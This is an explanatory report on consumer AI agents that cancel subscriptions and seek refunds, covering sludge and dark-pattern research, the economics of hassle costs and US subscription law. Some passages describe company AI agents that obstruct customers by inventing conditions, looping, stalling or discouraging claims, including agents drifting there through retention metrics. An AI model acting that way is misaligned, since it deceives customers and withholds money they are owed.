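# Consumers' AI agents and companies' AI agents that obstruct them

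## What obstruction is, and who the agents on each side are

Consumer AI agents are software that runs errands for a person, such as cancelling subscriptions, returning purchases, querying bills and asking for refunds. Several technology companies released such agents in the second half of 2026. The businesses these agents deal with use AI agents too, mainly to answer customers by chat and phone. Usually there is no conflict between the two sides. A customer asks for a refund that the company owes, and the company pays it. But a company sometimes earns more when the customer gives up, and then its website, phone line or AI agent may make the errand slower and harder than necessary. Companies did this long before they had AI, and researchers have studied it as "sludge" and "dark patterns".

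### Sludge, dark patterns and obstruction

Sludge is friction in a process that makes it harder for people to get what they want or what someone owes them. The economist Richard Thaler popularised the word. He and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had argued in their 2008 book *Nudge* that a better "choice architecture", the environment in which people choose, can help them choose well without removing any options. *Nudge, not sludge* (Thaler, 2018) gives satellite navigation as an example of a good nudge, since it proposes a route that the driver is free to ignore. Thaler uses "sludge" to mean "nudging for evil", which makes wise decisions harder. Sludge can discourage people from doing something in their interest, such as claiming a rebate, or encourage them to do something against it, such as putting money into a deal that is too good to be true (passage reproduced by The Decision Lab).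 In an interview for Quartz's *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*, Thaler said the two marks of sludge are "friction and bad intentions".

In *Sludge Audits*, Sunstein defines sludge as "excessive or unjustified frictions" that take people's time or money, may frustrate or humiliate them, and may keep them from getting things they need. The definition doesn't require intent. Sunstein adds that sludge can do far more harm than the institution behind it anticipates, because people have biases and limited attention. A company that adds another form may not know how many customers give up when they reach it. Governments also produce plenty of sludge, though they have no subscription revenue to protect. The OECD's *Fixing frictions* draws its advice from ten case studies of public services.

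Sunstein's version is the more practical of the two for anyone who builds or judges a consumer agent, because an outsider can count and time the steps in a cancellation but can't see why they are there.

The words "excessive" and "unjustified" matter because some friction protects people. A website that asks for confirmation before deleting an account can keep a customer from losing ten years of photographs by mistake. A phone company that checks a caller's identity before closing a line can stop a thief or a former partner from closing it. *Sludge and transaction costs* lists valid reasons for friction, including security, privacy, self-control problems and programme integrity (making sure that only people who qualify receive a benefit). Under Sunstein's definition, friction that serves such a purpose and is no greater than necessary is not sludge.

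Companies can claim that almost anything is for security. Sunstein's *Sludge and Ordeals* reviews the usual defences of friction and concludes that most are "far more attractive in principle than in practice". It proposes a form of cost-benefit analysis, which for a single step in a cancellation means asking what the step protects and whether something quicker would protect it as well. A code sent to the customer's phone easily passes this test, but a twenty-minute call to "verify the account" probably doesn't if the customer has already logged in with a password and a code.

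Newall (2022), in *What is sludge*, criticizes this definition for two reasons. First, Sunstein's own book includes cases where sludge leaves people better off, for instance by checking an impulsive act, so calling a friction sludge doesn't establish that it should be removed. Second, Newall finds the definition too narrow. Nudges use social influence as well as ease, and companies can misuse social influence as readily as friction. For example, a message such as "your friends will miss you" may keep someone paying even though it adds no steps or delay.

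The second term covers that gap. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users towards choices they would not otherwise make. The designer Harry Brignull coined the phrase in 2010, and the website now called Deceptive Patterns, which grew out of his work, includes Thaler's editorial in its reading list. The two ideas overlap wherever a design steers people by slowing them down, as when a company puts the cancel link four screens deep behind a bright "Keep my plan" button. They come apart at the edges:

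- A pre-ticked box that adds insurance to an order is a dark pattern without friction. It makes the purchase smoother than the buyer would want.
- A company that accepts cancellations only by posted letter, and says so clearly, has sludge without a dark pattern. Nothing on the page misleads anyone.
- An understaffed phone line is sludge that nobody may have intended. Designers usually build dark patterns on purpose, though a company that tests many versions of a page and keeps whichever loses the fewest customers can end up with one that no person ever designed.

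Obstruction is a narrower term for sludge or dark patterns that make a particular action, such as cancelling, harder than necessary. A tax form that confuses everybody equally is sludge but not obstruction, whereas a gym obstructs its members if it lets them join online in two minutes but cancel only by phone during office hours. The gym collects another month's fee from each member who puts off the call.

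### The usual tactics

Much of the obstruction that customers and their agents face comes from six tactics. Each can also have an innocent cause, so a single instance is weak evidence that a company is obstructing them deliberately.

| Tactic | What the customer meets | How it can arise innocently |
|---|---|---|
| Extra steps | More pages, forms or questions to leave than to join | A step confirms identity or warns about lost data |
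| Forced phone calls | Sign-up works online, but cancellation works only by phone | Staff need to speak to the account holder after suspected fraud |
| Chatbot loops | The chat keeps returning to the same menu or question and never reaches the action or a human | The software does not recognise the request |
| Repeated retention offers | A further discount, pause or credit after the customer has declined one | The second offer is better than the first, and staff think the customer would want to know |
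| Invented conditions | A fee, form or notice period that appears in no contract, policy or law | The agent relies on an old policy or makes a mistake |
| Silence | No reply, no confirmation, or a case that stays "under review" | A backlog, or a message in the wrong queue |

A retention offer is a discount, pause or credit for a customer who is trying to leave. The first offer may be worth taking. Loops and silence are both ways of stalling, or delaying an outcome without refusing it. Stalling is awkward to fight because the customer never receives a refusal to appeal. Invented conditions are easier to deal with in one respect, because they are factual claims that anyone with the contract can check.

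These tactics work on people because people get tired, bored or embarrassed, and have jobs to go to. Software has none of these problems, which is much of the appeal of having an agent deal with companies instead.

### What an AI agent is and how it acts

The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues define AI agents as "autonomous software systems that perceive, reason, and act in digital environments" to achieve goals for principals, the people or companies they act for. A user's agent acts for a consumer, and a company agent deals with customers on a company's behalf. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, an agent does things. For example, a chatbot helps with the wording of an email, while an agent can in theory read the incoming message, work out a reply and send it (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*).

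Most such agents run in a loop. A program gives a large language model the principal's goal and a description of the current situation. The model picks an action, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model as the new situation. The loop repeats until the model marks the task as finished, gets stuck or needs the principal's approval. The channel determines what the descriptions contain and which actions are possible.

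In a browser, the program passes the model the page's text, a screenshot, or both. The model chooses a link to click or words to type, then receives the next page. It therefore encounters a misleading button much as a person does.

In a chat, the model behind the user's agent reads each message from the company and writes the customer's reply, so the company's words are direct input to the agent's next decision.

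On a phone call, the software either transcribes the other party's speech for a model or sends the audio to a model that understands speech. The model then speaks a reply or presses a digit to choose from a recorded menu. While on hold, it goes a long time without new input.

### What consumers can use in late 2026

Rocket Money (2026), a personal finance company, launched an agent called Rowan on 25 August 2026 to monitor its customers' finances. According to PYMNTS's *This AI Agent Ends Subscriptions Without a Phone Call* (2026), Rowan texts customers when it finds a way to save money and then acts on it, for example by cancelling a forgotten subscription. Earlier finance apps mostly showed people what they had spent and left them to cancel subscriptions or call to negotiate bills themselves.

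Muse followed on 8 September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as a private personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". At launch, adults in the United States could use it through its own app or WhatsApp. It runs on a separate virtual machine, which also holds the user's data. Ortutay quotes Meta's announcement that Muse can "open a browser, fill out forms, and negotiate on their behalf". It can also pay at checkout through Link, a wallet from the payment company Stripe, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (2026), and it phones customer service, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). Amazon has refused Muse access to its site.

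OpenAI introduced its Dots on 29 September. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch announcement, describes an agent that is always on, has its own computer in the cloud and connects to more than 4,000 apps. Users reach it through ChatGPT, by text message or in workplace chat programs, and the page has a section on how they review and approve its actions. Much of the early publicity concerned office work. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, for example, mentions scheduling meetings and debugging computer systems. Household uses became more prominent on 2 December, when OpenAI extended Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that notices an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another example, the price of a television has dropped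 by $300 since the user bought it a few weeks ago. The Dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

By 9 November, Grok Bot, from the Grok line of AI products, was calling businesses for paying subscribers, working through phone menus, waiting on hold, negotiating bills and booking appointments, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). It calls from temporary numbers and provides a live transcript, so the user has a written record of what the company said. Users are legally responsible for the calls, including compliance with the laws on recording and robocalls. Long calls, including time spent on hold, use up a weekly allowance.

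The makers' pages describe what the agents can do but give no success rates, so the evidence of how well they work comes mostly from users' own accounts. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, from 25 November, describes Megan Roszak, an executive coach in San Francisco who uses an agent called Fo, from a smaller platform named Wajo. She used to neglect returning things she had bought on Etsy and Poshmark, but with Fo she got $250 back. Booking an appointment with her electric company through the agent saved her several calls and, she estimates, about 40 minutes. ABC News found similar stories about Muse on social media. One user said it had found and cancelled forgotten subscriptions, and another said it had negotiated a lower internet bill.

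These are success stories from people who chose to tell them, so they don't show how often agents fail. Roszak's story is also an example of how sludge costs people money even when no company has refused anything. She had left the $250 unclaimed because claiming it was annoying.

### Company agents, obstructive and otherwise

Businesses already have AI agents on their customer service lines, as PYMNTS notes in its report on Grok Bot, so a user's agent that calls a company may well reach another AI agent. A company agent works by the same loop, through the same channels. The company supplements the model with written instructions, documents such as refund policies and help pages, tools for looking up an account or issuing a credit, and some measure of how well it is doing. The important difference is that the company's tools let its agent, or a system behind it, pay a refund that a user's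 agent can only request.

A company's use of an AI agent is not obstructive in itself. An agent with the right tools can cancel a membership at three in the morning, in a single exchange, and send written confirmation. That involves much less sludge than a phone queue, and many companies have good reason to want it, since a customer who leaves easily may come back.

When a company agent gets in the way, there are three different explanations. Suppose a gym member asks in the chat to cancel, and the agent replies that members can cancel only by phone, although the gym's terms allow them to cancel online.

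The gym may have given its agent written instructions to obstruct, such as to send every cancellation request to the phone line or to make three offers before processing one. In that case, a person decided on the obstruction, and the instructions would prove it.

Or the gym may have given its agent an incentive to obstruct without meaning to. Say the gym adjusts the agent to maximise the share of members who stay, or the share of chats that end without involving a human employee. A member who gives up and closes the window counts as a success on both measures. If replies that mention the phone line lead more members to give up, the adjustments will favour those replies, and the managers may never learn why retention improved.

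Or the agent may just be incompetent. The help page it relies on may predate the gym's online cancellation, the agent may not be connected to the tool that ends a membership, or the model may have made the rule up.

The member sees the same sentence in all three cases, and a single conversation will rarely show which case it is. Many conversations might, because incompetence should produce errors in both directions, including refunds the company did not owe, while instructions and incentives to obstruct produce errors that nearly all favour the company. But a company quickly notices and fixes an agent that pays out too much, and has far less reason to look for mistakes that save it money. After a year of such selective repairs, an agent that began as merely incompetent can behave much like one told to obstruct.

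## Why obstruction pays companies

A company that owes refunds can profit from making them hard to get, even if it pays every customer who persists, as long as enough of the others give up. This matters to people who design consumers' agents, because such a company will often pay customers who keep pressing their claims.

### A simple model of giving up

Suppose a company owes a customer v dollars for a faulty kettle. To get the money, the customer has to find a form, wait on hold and explain the problem twice. The hassle cost, h, is the dollar value of the customer's time, effort and annoyance. The customer pursues the claim only if v is greater than h. Someone who would pay $30 to avoid the hassle drops a $20 claim and pursues a $70 one.

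Suppose the company has a large group of claimants, meaning everyone to whom it owes something, whether or not they ask for it. Their claims range evenly from $0 to $100, and each claimant has a hassle cost of $30. The 30% with claims under $30 give up. Their claims average $15, so the company keeps 30% of $15, or $4.50 per claimant. In general, if the hassle cost is h dollars, the share who give up is h/100 and their average claim is h/2, so the company keeps h²/200 per claimant.

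| Hassle cost | Claimants who give up | Company keeps, per claimant | Hassle for those who persist, averaged over all claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10% | $0.50 | $9 |
| $30 | 30% | $4.50 | $21 |
| $60 | 60% | $18 | $24 |

Companies with slow processes have the most to gain from making them slower, because the saving grows with the square of the hassle cost. One more dollar of hassle saves the company about 10 cents per claimant when the hassle cost is $10, and about 60 cents when it is $60.

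Customers lose far more from obstruction than the company gains. At a hassle cost of $30, they lose $4.50 each in unclaimed money and $21 in time and annoyance, a total of $25.50.

The $4.50 gain leaves out handling costs and lost goodwill. Handling costs could rise or fall, since fewer claims reach the staff but each one takes longer. Lost goodwill reduces the gain. If a typical customer would bring in $300 of future profit, driving away 15 of every 1,000 claimants would cancel the gain entirely. An online shop with many rivals could easily lose that many, but the only broadband provider in a town might not.

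Another assumption of the model is that customers know they will get the money if they persist. If they think they have only a 50% chance, a claim has to be worth more than $60 to justify $30 of hassle. Then 60% of claimants give up, and the company keeps an average of $18 per claimant instead of $4.50, assuming it would have paid everyone who persisted. A company agent that tells customers "we rarely approve these" can therefore quadruple the saving without adding any steps. A user's agent can undo much of this by looking up what the company owes. It can also do the waiting itself, which lowers h. Shahidi and colleagues expect cheap agents to take on many tasks that people would never have attempted, though companies may respond by adding more friction.

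### How tiers of staff screen complaints

Real companies put different obstacles in front of different customers. In one common arrangement, the first employee a customer reaches can offer only limited compensation, and to get more, the customer has to go through the extra hassle of escalating the case to a manager. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (2019), by the marketing professors Anthony Dukes and Yi Zhu, shows that a company can earn more with these tiers than without them. Customers with less serious complaints settle for what the first level offers, and some people with illegitimate claims drop out.

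The result holds even for a company that doesn't want to cheat its customers. In an early abstract of the work, Dukes's *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (2016), the company aims to minimise payouts while honouring legitimate complaints, and a tiered structure is the best way to do that.

A small change to the baseline example shows why tiers are attractive to companies. Suppose the first level pays up to $20 on request, and escalating costs the customer $30 in hassle. Customers with claims below $20 get everything. Those with claims between $20 and $50 take the $20 and stop, because the rest is worth less than the $30 of hassle. Only those with claims above $50 go on to a manager. The company still keeps $4.50 per claimant, but now every claimant gets something and only half go through the hassle, so the company probably angers fewer of them. For a user's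 agent, a quick partial offer is therefore weak evidence that the company won't pay more.

Dukes and Zhu also interviewed call-centre managers for a study, begun in 2015, of more than a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel, and described their findings in *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019). Most of the organisations had at least two levels of staff. One call centre in India, which served a seller of language courses, barred its first-level staff from giving refunds. They could send a replacement or report the status of an order, and they told anyone who insisted on a refund to call the American headquarters during business hours. The interviews confirm that companies use tiers, and the model explains how tiers could be profitable, but neither measures how much a given company saves.

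Hassle costs also differ between people. Dukes and Zhu cite surveys suggesting that women, African Americans and Latinos may face higher hassle costs when dealing with customer service. If so, these groups escalate less often and receive less compensation on average, even if every employee follows the same script. Zhu told the University of Minnesota that a company whose customers rarely complain could give its first-level staff even less authority, raise prices or lower quality.

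### When competition fails to remove the friction

In a competitive market, a rival could advertise easy refunds and win over frustrated customers. Dukes and Zhu expect this to fail where a company has few competitors, because angry customers have nowhere better to go. They cite a survey in which people were most frustrated with airlines and with internet, cable and telephone providers. They also mention United Airlines, which lost no noticeable market share after a video showed security staff dragging a passenger off a plane in 2017. This is only one company, and people choose flights mainly on price and schedule, but it suggests that customers will put up with a lot of bad treatment.

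Companies that depend on customers staying for years have more to lose from obstructing them. Zhu expects these companies to use fewer tiers and pay more compensation, but also to charge higher prices to cover the cost. The Marketing Science Institute, which helped fund the research, warns in *Customer Frustration by Design?* that deliberately frustrating customers can damage a company's reputation and eventually its profits.

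Having a direct competitor may not stop a company from obstructing shoppers, because friction can weaken competition. *Product Returns and the Value of Search Prominence* (2024) models two sellers, one of which is more prominent, so shoppers visit it first. When returning a product becomes slightly harder, fewer shoppers try the second seller, and fewer return what they bought. Both sellers raise their prices, the prominent one makes more profit, and consumers are worse off. This result holds only when the hassle of returning a product is small.

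Shoppers can compare prices in seconds, but most learn how a company handles refunds only when something goes wrong. A company that spends money on a better refund process may therefore attract few new customers by doing so.

If law or competition forces a company to drop the friction, it may raise its prices. Customers as a whole can still gain. In the baseline example, if the company removed the $30 hassle and raised prices enough to recover the $4.50 it lost per claimant, customers would be $21 per claimant better off overall. But some would lose, including people who never have a claim, because other people's unclaimed refunds had kept their prices low.

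### What inertia is worth to subscription sellers

Subscriptions are the best place to measure how much companies earn from customers who don't act. Unlike an unclaimed refund, a subscription that a customer doesn't cancel costs them more every month.

It is hard to tell people who want a subscription from people who have forgotten about it, since both keep paying. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) distinguishes them using payment card replacements. A subscription normally continues if the subscriber does nothing, but when a card expires or is lost, the subscriber usually has to give the seller the new card's details to keep the subscription. If everyone paying for a service wanted it, replacing the card should make little difference to how many stay subscribed.

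Subscribers were much more likely to stop paying when their card was replaced. The economists used records from a big American card network for 2017 to 2021 and followed about 635,000 subscriptions to ten popular services, including entertainment, security and newspapers. In an ordinary month, the share of the original subscribers still paying fell by 2 percentage points. Around a card replacement it fell by 8 points a month, with a sharp drop at all ten services. Spending on groceries and petrol recovered fully after the replacement, so it is unlikely that people had just moved their spending to another card while they waited for the new one.

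Einav and colleagues built two models to estimate how these drops affect revenue. In one, subscribers cancel when a service is no longer worth its price, but only in months when they think about it. The estimates imply that the average subscriber thinks about it in about 18% of months, or once every five or six months. In the other model, subscribers always pay attention but are deterred by the trouble of cancelling, which is much like h in the baseline example. Both models fit the data well, so we can't tell from the study how much of the effect comes from forgetting and how much from the trouble of cancelling.

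In the inattention model, inertia raises sellers' revenue by an average of 87%, with increases ranging from 14% to 230% across services. The service with the 230% increase keeps its average subscriber for 14.2 months, but would keep a fully attentive one for only 3.9 months. In the model with cancellation costs, the average increase is 120%. Requiring sellers to ask subscribers every six months whether they want to continue, and to end the subscription if they don't answer, would reduce the extra revenue by 45% in one model and 48% in the other.

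These figures cover all inertia, much of which needs no obstruction. A company that makes canceling easy still profits from people who forget to do it. The estimates also hold the original subscribers and the prices fixed, so they probably overstate what sellers gain overall. Einav and colleagues cite a field experiment with a European newspaper in which fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically, presumably because some foresaw that they would forget to cancel. In the models, anyone who leaves is also gone for good, whereas about 20% of those who left for two months or more came back during the study period.

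Even a much smaller effect would be worth a lot to a seller. Strulov-Shlain's *Discussion* of the study concludes that much of sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers, but adds that it is unclear how bad this is without knowing why they stay. Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more than the trouble of cancelling, although they call their evidence circumstantial. If they are right, an agent that checks a consumer's statements every month and asks about unused services could save more money than one that is only good at getting through cancellation pages.

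Attempts to stop companies profiting from customers' inertia can affect prices here too. *Trial Length, Pricing, and Rationally Inattentive Customers* (2025) models a rule that makes cancelling online as easy as signing up. In the model, sellers shorten free trials and rely less on customers forgetting to cancel. But if most subscribers who like the service would stay at a higher price, sellers raise the price to make up the lost revenue.

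### How much dark patterns add

The card data show what inertia is worth, but not how much a company can add to it by design. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) reports experiments on this with large samples of American adults, weighted to match the census. In one, participants answered questions for about ten minutes and then learned that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity theft protection plan. They believed their own money was at stake, though the researchers never charged anyone and explained the deception at the end.

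The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The control group could decline the plan easily, while the other two groups met either mild or aggressive dark patterns. According to the abstract on Deceptive Patterns, people who met mild dark patterns were more than twice as likely to stay enrolled as the control group, and those who met aggressive ones were almost four times as likely. Because the groups were assigned at random, the design of the screens must have caused the difference.

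The mild version may be the better choice for a company. It produced a smaller increase than the aggressive version, but the University of Chicago Law School reports that people who encountered it were less likely to get angry. A little friction can therefore bring in money while losing almost no goodwill, and anyone who judges a company only by its number of angry customers will miss this kind of obstruction.

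The experiments also found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were especially effective, and that price did little to explain who bought the plan when dark patterns were present. This is evidence against the simple model, in which people give up on small amounts and fight for large ones. If customers don't weigh the sum against the effort, or never realise they have a choice, a company can keep large sums as well as small ones.

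The participants were offered a product they hadn't asked for, from a company they had never heard of, at the end of a survey. A customer who has paid a gym for two years may be more determined to leave, or more used to paying. The twofold and fourfold differences are good evidence that design matters a great deal, but they don't predict how much a particular company would gain.

### Friction as a screen

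Companies have a serious argument for some friction. If refunds took one click and no evidence, some people would make false claims, and honest customers would face higher prices or stricter policies as a result. Dukes and Zhu give the example of a shop that asks customers to bring in a defective laptop. The trip is a nuisance, but it prevents refunds for laptops that work.

The general argument comes from welfare policy. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) asked how a government can help people in need when it can't observe who they are. They proposed that an "ordeal", a burden that benefits nobody directly, can help identify them. Suppose a payment would bring one applicant 100 units of benefit and another only 10. If applying imposes a burden of 11 units, the needier applicant still gains 89, while the other would lose by applying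 and doesn't. The 11 units are wasted, but the government no longer spends money on someone who hardly needs it.

If obstruction deters some customers, a company can afford to be more generous to the rest. In a numerical example about income support, Nichols and Zeckhauser limit how much a recipient may earn, so better-paid people have less reason to pose as poor. The government can then raise the payment by 26%, which leaves the recipient better off despite the limit. A company could similarly argue that a few checks let it offer a 90-day return policy instead of a 14-day one.

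But Nichols and Zeckhauser require that a restriction burden impostors substantially more than the people it is meant to help. The laptop check meets this condition because only an honest customer has a broken laptop to show. An hour on hold doesn't, because it takes as long for an honest customer as for a dishonest one. The wait deters people with small claims, whether or not the claims are true. In the baseline example, an honest customer with a $25 claim gives up, while a liar who asks for $90 carries on. Liars can also choose how much to ask for, and those who make false claims regularly know how to get through the process.

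Nichols and Zeckhauser want scarce welfare money to go where it does the most good, so it makes sense to discourage people who would benefit only a little. But a company that owes a customer a $25 refund owes it regardless of how much the customer needs it. A government designing an ordeal is also supposed to weigh the burden on applicants, whereas the burden on customers harms a company only if they complain or leave.

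### Who gives up

Even in welfare policy, ordeals often put off the wrong people. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) studied 118 closures of local Social Security offices in the United States, where staff help people apply for disability benefits. Those staff don't decide who qualifies medically, so a closure makes applying harder without changing the medical standard. The study compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later.

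Applications fell by 10%, but the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%, so the average applicant's chance of approval dropped by about 7%. The extra hassle therefore didn't mainly deter people with weak cases, since that would have raised the approval rate. The closures most affected people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings before they applied. The added burdens seem small, such as ten more minutes of driving and about five more minutes in the waiting room. Most of the effect came from crowding at the remaining offices and other difficulties of switching offices, and very little came from distance.

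Nichols and Zeckhauser had assumed that high earners lose the most by waiting, so a long queue would deter them. Deshpande and Li show that the same model gives the opposite result when the burden is mental effort. A twelve-page form is easier for an accountant than for someone who reads poorly or is ill. Dealing with customer service takes both time and mental effort, and a parent with two jobs may have neither a free hour for the call nor the patience to argue.

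The evidence is mixed. Deshpande and Li cite an experiment in Indonesia in which asking households to apply in person for a welfare programme, instead of enrolling them automatically, mainly put off richer households. They also cite an American experiment in which help with applying for food assistance brought in people who were healthier and qualified for smaller payments. Burdensome applications can therefore screen out people with less need, but adding to the burden may not improve the screening. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, an earlier paper on the Indonesian experiment, estimates that waiting times would have to triple, to nine hours or more, to have any further detectable effect on who applied.

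The kind of burden also affects who is hurt most. *Screening with tolls and damages* (2025) compares a queue, which takes up people's time before they are served, with a waiting list, which delays the service. An hour in a queue burdens patients about equally whatever their illness, but a month's delay is worst for those who need treatment now. Delaying a refund works like the waiting list. A customer with savings can wait six weeks for $200, while one who is short on the rent may settle for $120 today.

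## Finding out what the company owes the customer

Customers give up sooner when they doubt that the company will pay. An agent can remove much of that doubt by looking up the customer's entitlement, meaning what a law, contract or published policy gives them in their case. Knowing the entitlement also strengthens the customer's position, because a company may refuse a favour but breaks the law or the contract if it refuses what a statute or its own terms promise.

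### From a request to a demand

The agent can establish the entitlement in four steps:

1. Find out which country's or state's law applies. This usually depends on where the customer lives. Many companies' terms choose the law of the company's home instead, but in the EU such a clause can't take away the protections of the consumer's own country if the company sells there.
2. Find the contract. The agent needs the terms the customer accepted, the dates of purchase and renewal, and the name of the business that takes the money. Someone who subscribed to an app through Apple's store normally has to cancel with Apple, whatever the app's own chatbot replies.
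3. Look for a published policy, such as a refund page or a price-match promise, and save a dated copy. Policies are often more generous than the law.
4. Read the statute in an official text. The agent should check that it is in force, that it binds a company of this kind and size, and that no exception applies.

The agent then states the claim and its source in one sentence, such as "I bought these shoes on 2 December, and your returns page gives me 30 days to send them back for a full refund." The customer, a human employee or a company agent can check that in a minute. If the agent can't name a source, the customer is asking for a favour, and the agent should present it as one. Made-up legal claims are dishonest, and they give the company a good reason to ignore the next claim.

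Most American subscription rules cover how a customer cancels. They may give the customer a right to a cancel button without releasing them from the rest of a twelve-month commitment.

### Federal law in the United States

The main federal law on online subscriptions is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which Congress passed in 2010. It regulates "negative options". *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) defines these as sales terms that treat a customer's silence as consent to be charged. Examples include automatic renewals and free trials that turn into paid plans.

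The Act's core provision, in the U.S. Code's *Negative option marketing on the Internet* (2021), bars a seller from charging a consumer for an online negative option unless it discloses all material terms before taking billing details, obtains the consumer's express informed consent, and provides "simple mechanisms" for stopping the recurring charges. Congress didn't define "simple". The Act covers only online sales, so it doesn't help a gym member who signed a paper form at the front desk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, enforces the Act together with the states. Customers can't sue under it, but they can cite it to the company and in a complaint to the FTC.

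In October 2024 the FTC tried to be more exact with its "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required sellers to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit struck down the rule on 8 July 2025 (*Judgment*, 2025), shortly before companies had to comply with all of it. The FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis that the law requires for rules with large economic effects. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the court ruled only on this procedural point and said it did not endorse unfair or deceptive subscription practices.

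An AI agent could easily mistake the cancelled rule for current law, because the rule received a lot of news coverage in 2024 and the agent's language model may have been trained on that coverage. A company can correctly reject a demand based on the cancelled rule, even if the customer has a valid claim under ROSCA or state law.

The FTC restarted its rulemaking in March 2026 with *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), which invited comments until 13 April on how to improve the existing regulations. Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the FTC included no draft rule and asked whether a new one is necessary. No draft appears to have followed by early December. The surviving rule, from 1973, covers only plans such as product-of-the-month clubs, where the seller announces each item and ships it unless the customer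 declines. FTC staff estimated in 2024 that just 25 sellers were subject to it.

Enforcement continues without a new rule. The FTC lists cases since 2022 against Vonage, Amazon, Adobe, Uber, LA Fitness and Instacart. PYMNTS's *FTC Widens Subscription Crackdown With Sweeping Complaint Against Genesis Tech* (2026) describes another case, from July 2026, involving a network of apps, a $1.99 charge that became $45 a month, and a cancel button that led nowhere.

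Many of these cases also rely on section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in general. The FTC draws from it the principle that sellers must not impede the cancellation procedures they have promised, and should honour requests that follow them. So an agent that finds the procedure in the terms, follows it exactly and keeps proof has a good argument even where no statute prescribes a method.

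Federal law generally doesn't require a shop to take back a working product because the buyer has changed their mind, so the shop's own policy usually determines whether the customer gets a refund. It does require a seller that can't ship an online order on time to offer to cancel it and refund the money, and an airline that cancels a flight to refund passengers who decline the alternatives. States add their own rules. In California, a shop that gives customers fewer than seven days to get a refund or exchange must display that policy, and if it doesn't, customers can return goods for a refund within 30 days.

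### What the Amazon Prime case settled

The FTC's case against Amazon is the best available guide to what the agency thinks "simple" means. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleged that Amazon had knowingly complicated the cancellation of Prime, its paid membership, for years, and had substantially revised the process for at least some members shortly before the agency sued. By the agency's count, the old process had four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. The complaint also quotes an internal memo warning that "clarifying" the sign-up pages would cause a "shock" to business performance. The FTC later cited internal documents in which Amazon staff called leading consumers to unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer".

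The court never decided whether cancelling Prime had been simple. On 17 September 2025 the judge ruled that ROSCA applied to Prime and that Amazon had broken it by taking billing information before disclosing all the terms. A jury trial began on 22 September, but the FTC and Amazon settled on its fourth day, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025).

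Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion for refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) prohibits Amazon from making Prime cancellation "difficult, costly, confusing, or time consuming" and requires it to let members cancel through the same medium they used to sign up. Amazon neither admitted nor denied most of the allegations. According to Ho's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations*, Amazon maintains that the settlement only requires it to keep the process it already had.

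The order binds only Amazon, and a new FTC rule would replace its cancellation terms. An agent trying to cancel a meal-kit subscription can cite the order as evidence of how the FTC reads ROSCA, but not as a law the service has broken.

The refund terms also show what the FTC counts as harm. They cover people who started to cancel online but didn't finish, and people who accepted a "Save Offer" by mistake. The order's definition of a Save Offer includes any "reason to retain an agreement", so a page that lists the benefits a member would lose counts as one even without a discount.

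Originally, Amazon had to refund up to $51 automatically to people who had joined through the disputed pages and had hardly used their benefits. Others had to send in a claim form. A revised order has since made the payments automatic and raised the cap to $200, according to AARP. Many eligible people would probably never have sent back the form. Amazon had paid over $845 million by September 2026, and the FTC expects automatic refunds to continue through April 2027. An agent that manages the finances of a current or former Prime member should check whether a payment is due or has arrived.

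### California, from the cancel button to the human being

State law is often more exact than ROSCA. California's automatic-renewal law, for example, requires companies to let customers who signed up online cancel online, at will, without extra steps that obstruct or delay them. The company must provide either a prominent link or button, or a ready-made cancellation email that the customer only needs to send. It may require customers with an account to log in first. Di Giacomo's *Click-to-Cancel Rule and the Restore Online Shoppers Act* lists the California law, with its 2025 amendments, among the requirements that still apply after the Eighth Circuit's decision.

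Since July 2025, the law has also required companies that show a retention offer during an online cancellation to keep a "click to cancel" button, or something similar, visible next to it. Before making an offer by phone, a company must tell customers that they can complete the cancellation at any time by saying they want to cancel. An agent's clear "cancel" after the first offer therefore has legal force.

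New York City has had its own click-to-cancel rule since 1 October 2026. Under the rule, a subscription must be as easy to cancel as it was to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*).

None of this helps a customer whose billing dispute the company's chatbot can't handle. California has passed a separate law for that problem, AB 1609, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally and protects people whose account address is in California.

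During business hours, customers must be able to ask for a human in ordinary words or through a menu. The company must then make a good-faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment within one business day. After that, it must try not to keep them on hold for more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total. A company that offers phone support must post the number clearly on its website. It may not present a customer service chatbot as a human.

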